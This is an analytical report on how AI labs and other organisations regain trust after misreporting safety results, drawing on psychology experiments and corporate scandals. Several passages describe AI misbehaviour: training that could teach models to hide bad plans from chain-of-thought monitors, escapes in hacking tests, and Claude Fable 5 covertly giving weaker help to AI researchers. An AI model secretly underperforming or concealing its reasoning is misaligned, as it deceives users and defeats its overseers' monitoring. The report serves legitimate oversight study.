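| Transluce, from November | Selected models and OpenAI's own behaviour tests, for six weeks | No results about models used only internally |

Outsiders saw more of OpenAI after the summer than before it, but their freedom to publish improved less steadily. The monitoring review gave METR and Redwood deep access but less freedom to discuss redactions than they had in some earlier work, and they said they expected more openness next time. The improvements can't all be credited to evaluators who stayed and bargained, because OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers and the press. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the leading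 labs had also signed an accord at the White House in September that committed them to outside assessments.

These cases don't quite show what researchers do when they no longer believe a lab, because METR never said it had stopped believing OpenAI. It came closer with Anthropic, whose evidence on one risk it had judged inadequate. According to the list of posts in METR's *Updates*, it still tested another Anthropic model in September and reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report in October and November. An evaluator can evidently doubt a lab's argument in public and keep its access, at least with Anthropic.

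There may be more refusals than these cases suggest, since researchers can turn down a lab's invitation without announcing it. Refusing is also easier for some than for others. METR doesn't take payment from labs for its assessments, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to break with OpenAI. But it would then have no other way to see OpenAI's unreleased models.

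For now, evaluators are trying to keep working with labs without vouching for what they can't check. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if Apollo's team learns something from an OpenAI employee and can't establish it independently, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

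## Which responses to a misreport win trust back?

A lab accused of misreporting a safety result can deny it, apologise, promise to change or say nothing. Experiments about job applicants, players in a money game and scientists suggest that the response that wins back the most trust depends on whether people think the accused was careless or dishonest, and that it is not always the honest response. OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted mistakes in 2026, and experts' reactions give some idea of whether these findings apply to labs.

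### Carelessness and dishonesty

Psychologists call a breach of trust a competence violation if people blame it on a lack of skill or care, and an integrity violation if they blame it on dishonesty or broken principles. The same wrong number in a system card could therefore be either, depending on what people believe caused it.

People seem to judge ability and honesty differently. A good performance can make up for a poor one, since someone who has finished a marathon can evidently run one, even if they have a bad race the next month. But one invented score is strong evidence that a lab is dishonest, and a hundred accurate system cards are only weak evidence that it is honest, because even liars tell the truth most of the time.

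An apology admits guilt and implies that the offender will do better. People have good reason to believe the implied promise after a mistake, but after a lie, the admission does more damage and a promise of honesty is harder to believe.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, compared apologies with denials in two studies. Participants judged an accountant who was applying for a job and had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. The accusation was either that the accountant hadn't known the tax rules well enough or that the accountant had broken them on purpose. Apologizing restored trust better than denying when the accusation was incompetence, but denying worked better when it was dishonesty. An apology also worked better if evidence of guilt later emerged, and a denial worked better if evidence of innocence did.

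A lab that denies a lie may keep more trust than if it had confessed, but it could lose more if the lie is exposed. Suppose people's trust in a lab would be 3 out of 10 if it confessed to inventing a score, 5 if it denied this and nobody could prove otherwise, and 1 if it denied it and someone did. Denying would then preserve more trust on average if the chance of exposure were below 50%. Meta denied mixing scores from different versions of Llama 4, but its own chief AI scientist later contradicted the denial. A false denial is more tempting when the result comes from private logs of an unreleased model, because outsiders can check less and exposure is less likely.

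These findings are about what restores trust, whether or not the person deserves it. A guilty applicant who denied everything would get more trust than one who confessed. An honest lab that has done wrong has to apologise, which is also what writers on corporate crises have generally recommended.

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, that silence combines the weaknesses of apology and denial. After an accusation of dishonesty, silence, like an apology, doesn't dispute the person's guilt. After an accusation of incompetence, silence, like a denial, gives no sign that the person will improve. OpenAI came close to silence over its Astra announcement when it said it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post. A company may have a good legal or security reason to keep quiet, but outsiders can't tell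 whether it does.

### Selfishness and lies

Trust may take many encounters to rebuild. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied this in *Promises and Lies*, using a game in which people repeatedly decided whether to hand money to a partner, who could share the proceeds or keep them all. After some selfish behaviour, the partner began to act fairly every time, and trust recovered.

A promise to change significantly sped up the recovery of trust, but it worked less well if the partner had also deceived people. After deception, trust never fully recovered, even when people received a promise and an apology and then saw a consistent run of fair behaviour.

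Since the selfish actions were the same in both cases, the deception must have done the lasting damage. In the invented example, a lab promised outside virologists four weeks with its model and gave them one. They lose three weeks whether the lab admits this in its system card or writes that they had all four. If people react as they did in the game, the lab can recover by keeping its next few promises if it admits the shortfall, but may never fully recover if it lies. A laboratory game can't show whether trust would return over several years, however.

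The players could see for themselves that their partner had started to behave fairly, but readers of system cards can't see whether a lab has done the same. If a lab published ten honest cards in a row after a scandal, a reader who couldn't check them would have seen no evidence that the lab had changed. Outside checks may therefore be necessary for a lab to regain trust, as well as useful for detecting misreports.

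### Scientists who admit doubts

A scientist admitting that an old study was weak is a closer parallel to a lab correcting a system card. Altenmüller and colleagues, whose earlier work suggested that self-criticism raises trust, ran two experiments on such admissions. The second experiment changes how to interpret the first.

In that second experiment, people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Kugler, about one of his past studies. Depending on the version, he said he had no doubts about the findings, said he had some, or didn't mention doubts. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 6, from the 288 people whose answers counted.

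| What Dr Kugler said | Honesty and goodwill | Expertise | Credibility of his future research |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no doubts | 4.23 | 4.56 | 3.63 |
| Nothing about doubts | 4.79 | 5.10 | 4.24 |
| He had some doubts | 5.00 | 5.14 | 4.28 |

The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. People rated Dr Kugler lower when he claimed certainty, but they did not clearly rate him higher when he admitted doubt. A lab may therefore gain little trust by raising problems with its own past tests, though it can lose a good deal by insisting that nothing was wrong.

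Willingness to change mattered more than admitting weaknesses. In the first experiment, with 337 people, another fictional psychologist either admitted weaknesses in an old study or said it had none, and then said whether he would adopt reforms such as sharing his data. People rated his honesty and goodwill at 3.83 if he admitted weaknesses but refused to change anything, and at 4.65 if he said there were no weaknesses but planned to adopt some of the reforms.

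Whether the psychologist planned to adopt some of the reforms or many made no clear difference. This helps anyone who can offer only modest changes, but a lab could exploit it by promising only small ones. Participants had only the psychologist's word that he would adopt any reforms.

The scenario was also mild, since nobody had accused either psychologist of anything and no one had come to harm. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and social networks. They excluded 184 of the 521 people who finished the first experiment, more than half of them for being wrong about what the psychologist had said. Newspaper readers make that mistake too, so an apology in a newspaper may have less effect than one in an experiment.

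Admitting an error can also raise trust in someone's honesty while lowering trust in their expertise. Altenmüller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which readers thought a science blogger who corrected an overblown claim was more honest and better-meaning, but less expert, than one who admitted nothing. The psychologist in Altenmüller and colleagues' own first experiment did not seem less expert, perhaps because he explained that he had since learned more about methods. The blogger's error may have looked like carelessness, which could happen again. If this explanation is right, a lab that corrects a score should also explain what it has learned about its tests, because readers would otherwise learn only that the old score was wrong.

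Doubts about a study's methods concern competence, which may explain why denying them hurt Dr Kugler even though denial helped the accountant accused of dishonesty. The accountant who had only misunderstood the tax rules also did better by apologising. Neither experiment included a scientist who confessed to hiding results.

### What other scientists think

A lab's audience also includes other researchers. Fetterman and Sassenberg, in *The reputational consequences of failed replications and wrongness admission among scientists* (2015), asked published scientists to imagine that a finding, either their own or someone else's, had failed to replicate. The scientists expected the failure to damage their own reputations more than they thought it should damage a colleague's. They also thought better of researchers who admitted they were wrong than of those who didn't.

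These were opinions about imaginary cases, but a study of actual citations had a similar result. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones, found that after a retraction, other scientists cited the author's earlier papers less, but not when the author had reported the error.

The result is encouraging because citations record what scientists did. But people who fake data rarely turn themselves in, so most self-reported retractions were probably for honest mistakes, which other scientists might have forgiven whoever had found them. Researchers can't randomly assign authors to confess, so it is hard to tell how much of the forgiveness was due to the confession. As in the worked example about AI labs, owning up is a good sign only while unreliable people do it less often than careful ones.

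Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme's experiment on failed replications fits less well, since the public gave a researcher little credit for repeating her own study and publishing the failure. Perhaps people don't count a failed replication as an admission unless the researcher says she was wrong.

### Explaining what has changed

Experiments on telling people about psychology's reforms seem to contradict one another. Wingen and colleagues found that short texts about the reforms did not clearly restore trust, but a detailed video raised it in a later experiment in Germany.

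That experiment randomly divided 390 people into two groups. One watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about psychology's failed replications and their causes. The other watched the same material plus three and a half minutes on what psychologists had changed, including journal and funder rules. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in researchers averaged 5.2 in the second group and 5.0 in the first.

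The results are more similar than they look. Wingen's reform texts raised trust by 0.14 points in one study and 0.19 in another, and the video raised it by 0.2. Most of Wingen's groups had fewer than 100 people, too few to distinguish differences that small from chance, while the German experiment had nearly 200 in each group. If all three estimates are about right, hearing about reform raises trust slightly. Both German groups had heard the bad news first, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the lost trust came back.

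Sample size doesn't explain everything. Anvari and Lakens had about 280 people in each group, and those who read about reforms did not end up more trusting than those who read only about the failures. The text on reforms was 160 words long. According to Altenmüller and colleagues, Anvari and Lakens thought readers might have found the reforms too weak, or been surprised that scientists weren't already working that way. A lab that announces it will now check its marking scripts might likewise make people wonder what it did before.

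The video had a side effect of this kind. People who heard about psychologists' reforms rated their trust in current findings higher than the other group did (5.3 against 5.0), but their trust in findings from before the crisis lower (3.7 against 4.4). If readers treated a lab in the same way, a convincing account of its new safeguards would lower their confidence in its earlier safety reports, and that would be a reasonable response.

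### OpenAI's training error

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a mistake that could have weakened one of the main methods for monitoring AI models. Advanced models write out their reasoning as they work, and labs search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. During training, other models grade the results. If the graders can read the reasoning, they may give lower marks when it mentions a bad plan. Training would then reduce such mentions without necessarily reducing bad behaviour.

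OpenAI searched its past training with a system it had built to detect this error, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this had happened in 1.5% of practice attempts. OpenAI argued that the error had probably done little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' marks and the company's measure of how easy a model is to monitor had stayed fairly constant.

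OpenAI shared a draft of its post about accidentally grading CoT during RL with Redwood Research's staff, and edited it to answer their most important questions. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the extra worry about using the affected models that news of the error would otherwise have caused.

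One remaining worry was that the harm could be too rare to show up in an average. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts and the graders marked it down each time. That would be only 15 in every million attempts overall, but labs train models so extensively that it might be enough to stop the model from mentioning such goals. OpenAI staff thought this unlikely, but couldn't tell the reviewer why. They also couldn't disclose how much training the model had received, because that was commercially sensitive. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the error had led models to leave out something worrying.

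The reviewer then judged the post very reasonable if the gaps in the evidence had innocent explanations. It looked a bit worse if readers ignored every claim that OpenAI hadn't backed up. If they assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure them, the reviewer found the post "absolutely not convincing".

So the correction worked best on people who still trusted OpenAI. To convince people who had stopped believing it, the company would have had to publish more evidence than it did. A lab that explains itself only after a scandal will therefore have to disclose more than it would have before, including things it regards as trade secrets.

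Redwood's reviewer had a stake in the review, since Redwood works with labs and used the review to invite others to send it similar documents. But the criticisms were specific, and readers could see that OpenAI's changes improved its post.

### Anthropic's revised rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of the company's models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed several protections, including filters that block dangerous conversations and manual vetting of users exempt from those filters.

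In August the company changed the February rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains why. For 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages with the models there. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review.

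The February report was a misreport, though apparently an honest one. Anthropic now says it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic used one of its models to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

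This is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job in one of those exercises, which would have been a good place to hide. If 20 of the 378 conversations had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 18% of the time. Anthropic also concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

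The August report separately raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions, again from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported the old rating but that recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain.

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the report in a blog post, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but he hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. He called himself "a big fan" of the report, though he found its safety arguments weaker than he had hoped. He came away slightly less confident that the risk was low and leaned towards calling it "medium".

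Perhaps an honest correction should lead readers to believe the lab more and worry more about its models. Aaron Scher, whom thezvi quotes, praised Anthropic for releasing the information but wrote that this was "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence". Readers of the science blogger's correction had reacted similarly, trusting the blogger's honesty more and the blogger's skill less.

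It doesn't help that some of the mistakes were repeats. Anthropic had also let graders see its models' reasoning in 5.1% of the affected training for Mythos Preview. It wrote that it had believed it had removed almost all the causes of this error, but then found more. It had again trained models on a collection of transcripts of AI deception that it had meant to filter out. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, trust returned after a consistent run of good behaviour. A lab that keeps reporting the same fault is being honest each time, but it doesn't build up such a run.

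### What METR's review could and couldn't fix

METR had already criticised the February report's section on models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives more detail on the survey behind Anthropic's conclusion. Sixteen employees answered questions about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. The most sceptical answer available was that the chance was below 50%, so an employee who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

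Five of the 16 participants at first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model had reached the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

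METR's two reviews of Anthropic's report offer rare evidence of what a correction can repair. METR based one on the original report and the other on the assumption that Anthropic would make the changes METR expected. With the misleading sentence fixed, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. It still judged the evidence inadequate, because the survey was weak even when described more accurately.

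Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. This counts in its favour, because a company that only wanted to look open could have invited a reviewer without allowing full publication.

But METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later found the more serious error. Someone who had heard that outsiders examined the February report might easily have assumed the review covered those sections too.

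### An apology for hidden limits

Anthropic's other correction of 2026 took about a day. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people working on advanced AI development, and that they would not be told. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

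The system card was accurate, so this was not a misreport of a safety result, but the product itself would have misled people. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have recorded a poor score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

Critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science".

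Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". From then on, Fable 5 would notify users whenever it passed their request to a weaker model. But Anthropic kept the restriction, saying that its terms already banned using its models to build competing ones and that it wanted to keep America's adversaries from improving their AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

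"The wrong tradeoff" describes an error of judgement, but Ball and Lambert were complaining about secrecy, which is a matter of integrity. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an apology should do less to answer a complaint about integrity. However, Anthropic could hardly have denied a policy it had published, and it also ended the secrecy, which was better than an apology alone.

The change couldn't satisfy people who objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. In a June 11 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the end of the invisible limits but wanted Anthropic to drop such refusals altogether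 (Willison, 2026).

These are the reactions of a few prominent people, mostly from the first two days. Nobody surveyed AI researchers before and after the apology, so we can't say how much trust Anthropic lost because of the policy or how much it regained.

### Choosing which errors to confess

The same objection applies to all of these corrections. A lab decides which of its errors to make public, so it could admit only the minor ones and gain a reputation for candour that makes people less likely to suspect the rest. This would be selective reporting even though each admission was true.

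In his review, Mowshowitz wrote that he would think slightly better of Anthropic if the failures it disclosed were typical and made up a large share of the total. It would be bad news if they were a small part of a long list, or if the company was holding back worse ones, but he had no way to find out which was true.

The August report contains one hint about how a lab might win trust back. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the draft for omissions. According to The Next Web, the critique called the section candid and largely faithful. But it also objected that Anthropic had blacked out the whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, instead of publishing a less detailed version. Anthropic printed the objection and called the criticisms fair, but kept the incident secret. A 24-minute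 review by a company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside one. Still, a company interested only in its image would probably have left the critique out.

An admission is also weaker evidence of honesty when outsiders are about to discover the problem, because the lab gives up little by making it. Anthropic began searching its tests for escapes two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the three incidents it found. Anthropic also ended Fable 5's hidden limits only after an outcry.

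Because the logging was also off, discovering that the filters were missing meant going back to the raw transcripts, which outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for years, so this disclosure is better evidence of honesty than the other two. It was also embarrassing, which counts against the idea that the company admits only trivial mistakes.

A lab could answer the objection more fully by letting an outsider see its complete internal list of incidents. Suppose the invented lab has 20 incidents on its list and has published 8. Three of the other 12 are worse than anything it has disclosed. A reviewer who picked 5 of the 12 at random would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of those three. If she did, she could say publicly that the published incidents weren't typical, without revealing any details. The lab might keep a false list, but that would mean deceiving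 its own staff or persuading them to lie.

No lab is known to have offered this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out. METR has since reviewed two sections, which lets it judge the arguments in those sections but not how many incidents Anthropic left out of the rest.

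## Has trust returned to organisations caught misreporting safety?

The best evidence on whether trust returns over the years comes from the histories of real organisations. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, closed before anyone could find out whether it would regain trust. Severn Trent Water, a British utility, and Siemens, a German engineering company, recovered by most available measures. Many researchers still shun the tobacco industry.

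### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The morning after the crash, its employees gave NHTSA a verbal summary that left out the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the company sent NHTSA the full video the same day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A second report, ten days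 after the crash, left it out again. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, after NHTSA had seen the video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that nobody had intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" mentality, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Employees had wanted to show the video without explaining it. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video because the company was fixated on blaming the human driver.

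The law firm's clients included both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding, though companies sometimes accept a charge to end a case. An AI lab's own inquiry into a misreport could likewise include harsh criticism of the lab's management but still judge its motives too leniently.

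California suspended Cruise's licence within weeks of the crash. The company stopped its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive and other senior leaders resigned, and it promised to focus on "earning back public trust", according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise published the law firm's findings and parted with the employees it held responsible. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, which required the company to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations and to attend quarterly meetings for at least two years.

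Cruise had new leaders, a public investigation, an admission of guilt and outside supervision, but these measures had little time to take effect. GM executives said for more than a year that Cruise's taxis would soon be back, according to Mathews (2024). In December 2024, GM abruptly stopped funding them.

GM said it was retreating from robotaxis because of the time and money they would need and the growing competition, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. GM did not mention trust. The $2 million in penalties can hardly have mattered to a company that had already lost billions on Cruise. Losing the California permits probably mattered more, because Cruise could not carry passengers in its home city while its rivals could.

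### Did Cruise's rivals suffer?

In San Francisco, support for driverless taxis is now well above its level before the crash. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that 44% of voters were in favour in September 2023, a month before the crash, and 67% in July 2025. Opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF campaigns for wider use of the cars, but a later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters was also fairly positive. According to Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% were negative.

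Neither poll shows whether support fell after the crash and then recovered, or kept rising. GrowSF's first poll was also taken after earlier incidents, particularly with Cruise, had made some residents sceptical.

Meanwhile, Waymo, Cruise's largest rival, published a good deal of safety data. GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025) describes a public collection of crash data and a study, accepted by an academic journal, of 56.7 million miles of driving. In a poll of people who support driverless taxis, the most common reason, given by 30%, was that the cars are safer than human drivers. The data may have persuaded some of them, though San Franciscans also see the cars every day. Not everyone believes the companies' figures. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, has long questioned reports that the cars make streets safer.

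National polls suggest that the crash did little to change opinion elsewhere. AAA, an American motoring organisation, asks drivers every year whether they are afraid of self-driving vehicles. Before the crash, the share who said yes had risen from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet. In the first survey after the crash, it was 66% (CollisionWeek, *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists*, 2024). By 2025 it was about 60%, and 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% the year before (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The 2025 survey covered only 888 adults, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

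San Franciscans may be more positive than other Americans because they are more familiar with the cars. Batur and Pendyala found in early 2026 that only about one in 14 American adults had ridden in a self-driving vehicle.

AI labs can't count on familiarity in the same way. A passenger learns a little about whether the taxis are safe from 50 safe rides, but someone who asks a chatbot for 50 recipes learns nothing about whether it could help a terrorist make a weapon. They may come to trust the company anyway.

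### Severn Trent Water

*Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) describes what happened after Severn Trent Water was found to have given false performance figures to Ofwat, the industry regulator. The company's position was much like an AI lab's. Ofwat used the company's own figures to set its prices and lacked the resources to audit them. About 4 million homes and businesses depended on the company and could not switch to another.

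In 2002 an employee warned his boss that meeting Ofwat's targets on paper would mean being "economical with the truth". The boss approved the false figures anyway. Two years later another employee used the company's whistleblowing procedure to report that managers had told him to manipulate data on leaks and unpaid bills. The company publicly denied any deceit and put him through a disciplinary hearing led by one of the managers he had accused. The company's auditors investigated, but senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report, and the board sent Ofwat only an edited summary. In November 2004 a national newspaper published the whistleblower's story.

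A new board took over early the next year and handled the next scandal very differently. In February 2006 it learned that the customer relations department had also been distorting its figures. It alerted Ofwat, agreed terms for an investigation and promised to disclose everything. The investigators soon found a document with instructions for visits by outside assessors. Staff were to hide the manuals they normally used, bring out the official ones and follow the correct procedures until the assessors left. The company gave the document to Ofwat straight away. An evaluator who spends a few days at an AI lab could easily miss a similar arrangement.

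The company apologised, cut bills on Ofwat's orders and volunteered £10.6 million in refunds. In April 2008 Ofwat fined it £35.8 million, about 3% of its annual revenue. That July it pleaded guilty in a criminal court, where the judge halved a £4 million fine because the company had admitted guilt early and cooperated.

By then its performance had improved greatly. It had ranked last in the industry for customer satisfaction in 2005–06 but ranked first from 2008 to 2010. It also began to meet its leakage targets, after missing them from 2003 to 2007. In 2009 a panel that included consumer groups and investors named it Utility of the Year.

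None of this measures trust directly, as Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge. Customers of a monopoly stay whether they trust it or not. Some of the performance figures presumably came from the company, so they would persuade only people who already believed it had stopped cheating. Ofwat's behaviour is better evidence, since it let the new managers investigate their own customer relations department when it could have insisted on an outsider. The researchers interviewed five senior managers, who had reason to praise the new regime, and one union official, but checked their accounts against company documents and 241 news reports.

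Kim and colleagues found that denial works better than apology after an accusation of dishonesty, but not when evidence of guilt emerges later. Gillespie and colleagues argue that the Severn Trent case counts against this finding, but the company's old board denied the accusation while a whistleblower held the evidence.

The honesty did not spread to the rest of the parent company. In 2010 inspectors found fabricated results at a laboratory run by a sister business. The parent company cooperated quickly, dismissed two senior people and agreed in 2012 to sell the business. An AI lab could similarly reform its biology testing after a scandal but leave the same faults in its hacking tests.

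### Siemens

Siemens' offence was bribery, so it is only indirect evidence about safety reports. It is useful because it was a clear case of dishonesty by a whole organisation and researchers followed the aftermath for years.

Police raided Siemens's headquarters in November 2006, and investigators uncovered more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments. The chief executive and the chairman resigned the next year, both denying that they had known about the payments. The company paid a €201 million fine in Germany, then pleaded guilty in the United States, where it paid a $450 million fine and gave up $350 million in profits. In all, the scandal cost Siemens about $2.5 billion.

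*Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer, 2015) examines 458 newspaper articles and counts 43 measures that Siemens took against corruption, most often changes to its rules. The company also set up a hotline for whistleblowers, offered an amnesty to most employees who said what they knew, and punished about 500 people. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, monitored its progress from outside.

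Shareholders, journalists and anti-corruption campaigners expressed a lot of distrust in 2006 and 2007. During 2008 this faded, and approval took its place.

Employees were much less happy. In September 2007 Siemens issued a ten-page guideline on presents and invitations, which the works council called "totally impracticable". One journalist asked whether staff could still have coffee with a business partner without arousing suspicion. Siemens spent the next few years simplifying and loosening its rules, and in 2010 put a former salesman in charge of compliance to make them more practical. Employees' complaints about distrust disappeared from the newspapers after mid-2008, but expressions of trust remained rare and came mostly from top management.

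Fewer complaints in print don't prove that trust came back, because newspapers choose whom to quote and may have lost interest in the story. The new rules also came at the same time as new leaders, large fines and an outside monitor, so Eberl and colleagues can show that outsiders' trust rose as the rules changed, but not that the rules caused it.

A lab might react to a scandal by requiring legal approval for every sentence its researchers write about a test. This could reassure readers of system cards, but the researchers might then write less down.

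### Tobacco companies

Tobacco companies have had far longer to regain trust than any of the other organisations. For decades they publicly disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease. In 1998 the largest American companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking and ordered them to publish corrections. They appealed for years, and the main corrections began to appear only in late 2017.

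Many journals and universities still refuse the tobacco industry's money. *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering research funded by tobacco companies in 2010, and the *BMJ* did so in 2013. Such a ban is much harsher than giving studies less weight, as some doctors do with drug companies' trials, because it excludes sound studies along with bad ones.

The companies' past deceit is one reason for these bans on tobacco funding, but some researchers would refuse the money even if the companies had always been honest, because cigarettes kill people. Refusing is also easier for scientists who study smoking than for evaluators of unreleased AI models, because the scientists don't need a tobacco company's permission to study smokers, while the evaluators need the lab to give them access to the model.

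### Comparing the four

| | Cruise | Severn Trent Water | Siemens | Tobacco companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leaders | Within months | Within months of the press reports | Within a year | No single clear-out |
| Admission | Corrected its report after a month; accepted a criminal charge after 13 | Denied at first; new board apologised in 2006 | Pleaded guilty in 2008 | Fought the ruling for years |
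| Cost | $2 million in penalties, and lost permits | About £38 million in fines, plus lower bills | About $2.5 billion | At least $206 billion |
| Outside checks | Regular reports to NHTSA | Ofwat and fraud investigators | Independent monitor | Lawsuits that brought internal documents to light |
| What followed | Closed after 14 months | Industry award after five years | Outsiders' distrust faded after about two years | Many journals still refuse their money |

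The size of the penalty doesn't predict whether trust returned. Tobacco companies paid by far the largest penalties, and many scientists still don't trust them.

Severn Trent, Siemens and Cruise all replaced their leaders, admitted guilt and let outsiders check on them, but only Severn Trent and Siemens recovered. One difference is that those two had profitable businesses that could sustain them while they rebuilt trust. Severn Trent announced a 30% rise in profit in the same week in 2006 that it offered to compensate more customers. Cruise was losing money and depended on GM's willingness to keep funding it.

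Four hand-picked cases can't show what causes trust to return. Suppose 36 companies misreport something, 27 replace their leaders and nine don't, and a third of each group regains trust. Nine companies with new leaders and three with their old ones would then recover. Someone who studied only those 12 would find new leaders in three-quarters of them and might conclude that replacing leaders had worked, when it had made no difference.

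Researchers are more likely to study organisations that regained trust than those that didn't. Gillespie and colleagues chose Severn Trent partly because its senior managers were willing to give interviews and share internal documents. A company still hiding something would be unlikely to do that, and one that had closed would have no managers to interview.

### Confidence in science over decades

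Surveys of confidence in science give little sign that a scandal does lasting damage to trust in a whole institution after the people responsible have gone. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that most people trust scientists at least moderately. But they measured trust only once, so their results can't show whether it had fallen or recovered.

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since the 1970s, and their answers changed little before the pandemic. Woo-Suk Hwang's cloning fraud and psychology's failed replications both became public during that time. They may have had little effect on confidence because few people heard about them, as Mede and colleagues found in Germany, or because scientific successes offset them.

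This offers AI companies little reassurance, because science had a long record of useful discoveries and a good reputation before these scandals, whereas few Americans trust AI companies.

### Expert grades for AI labs

No AI lab has a track record long enough for a similar study. The oldest well-known case, Meta's release of Llama 4, dates only from April 2025. The closest substitute is a series of expert grades. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of how responsibly they develop AI. They used evidence up to June 3, before the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over the Astra scores.

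| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
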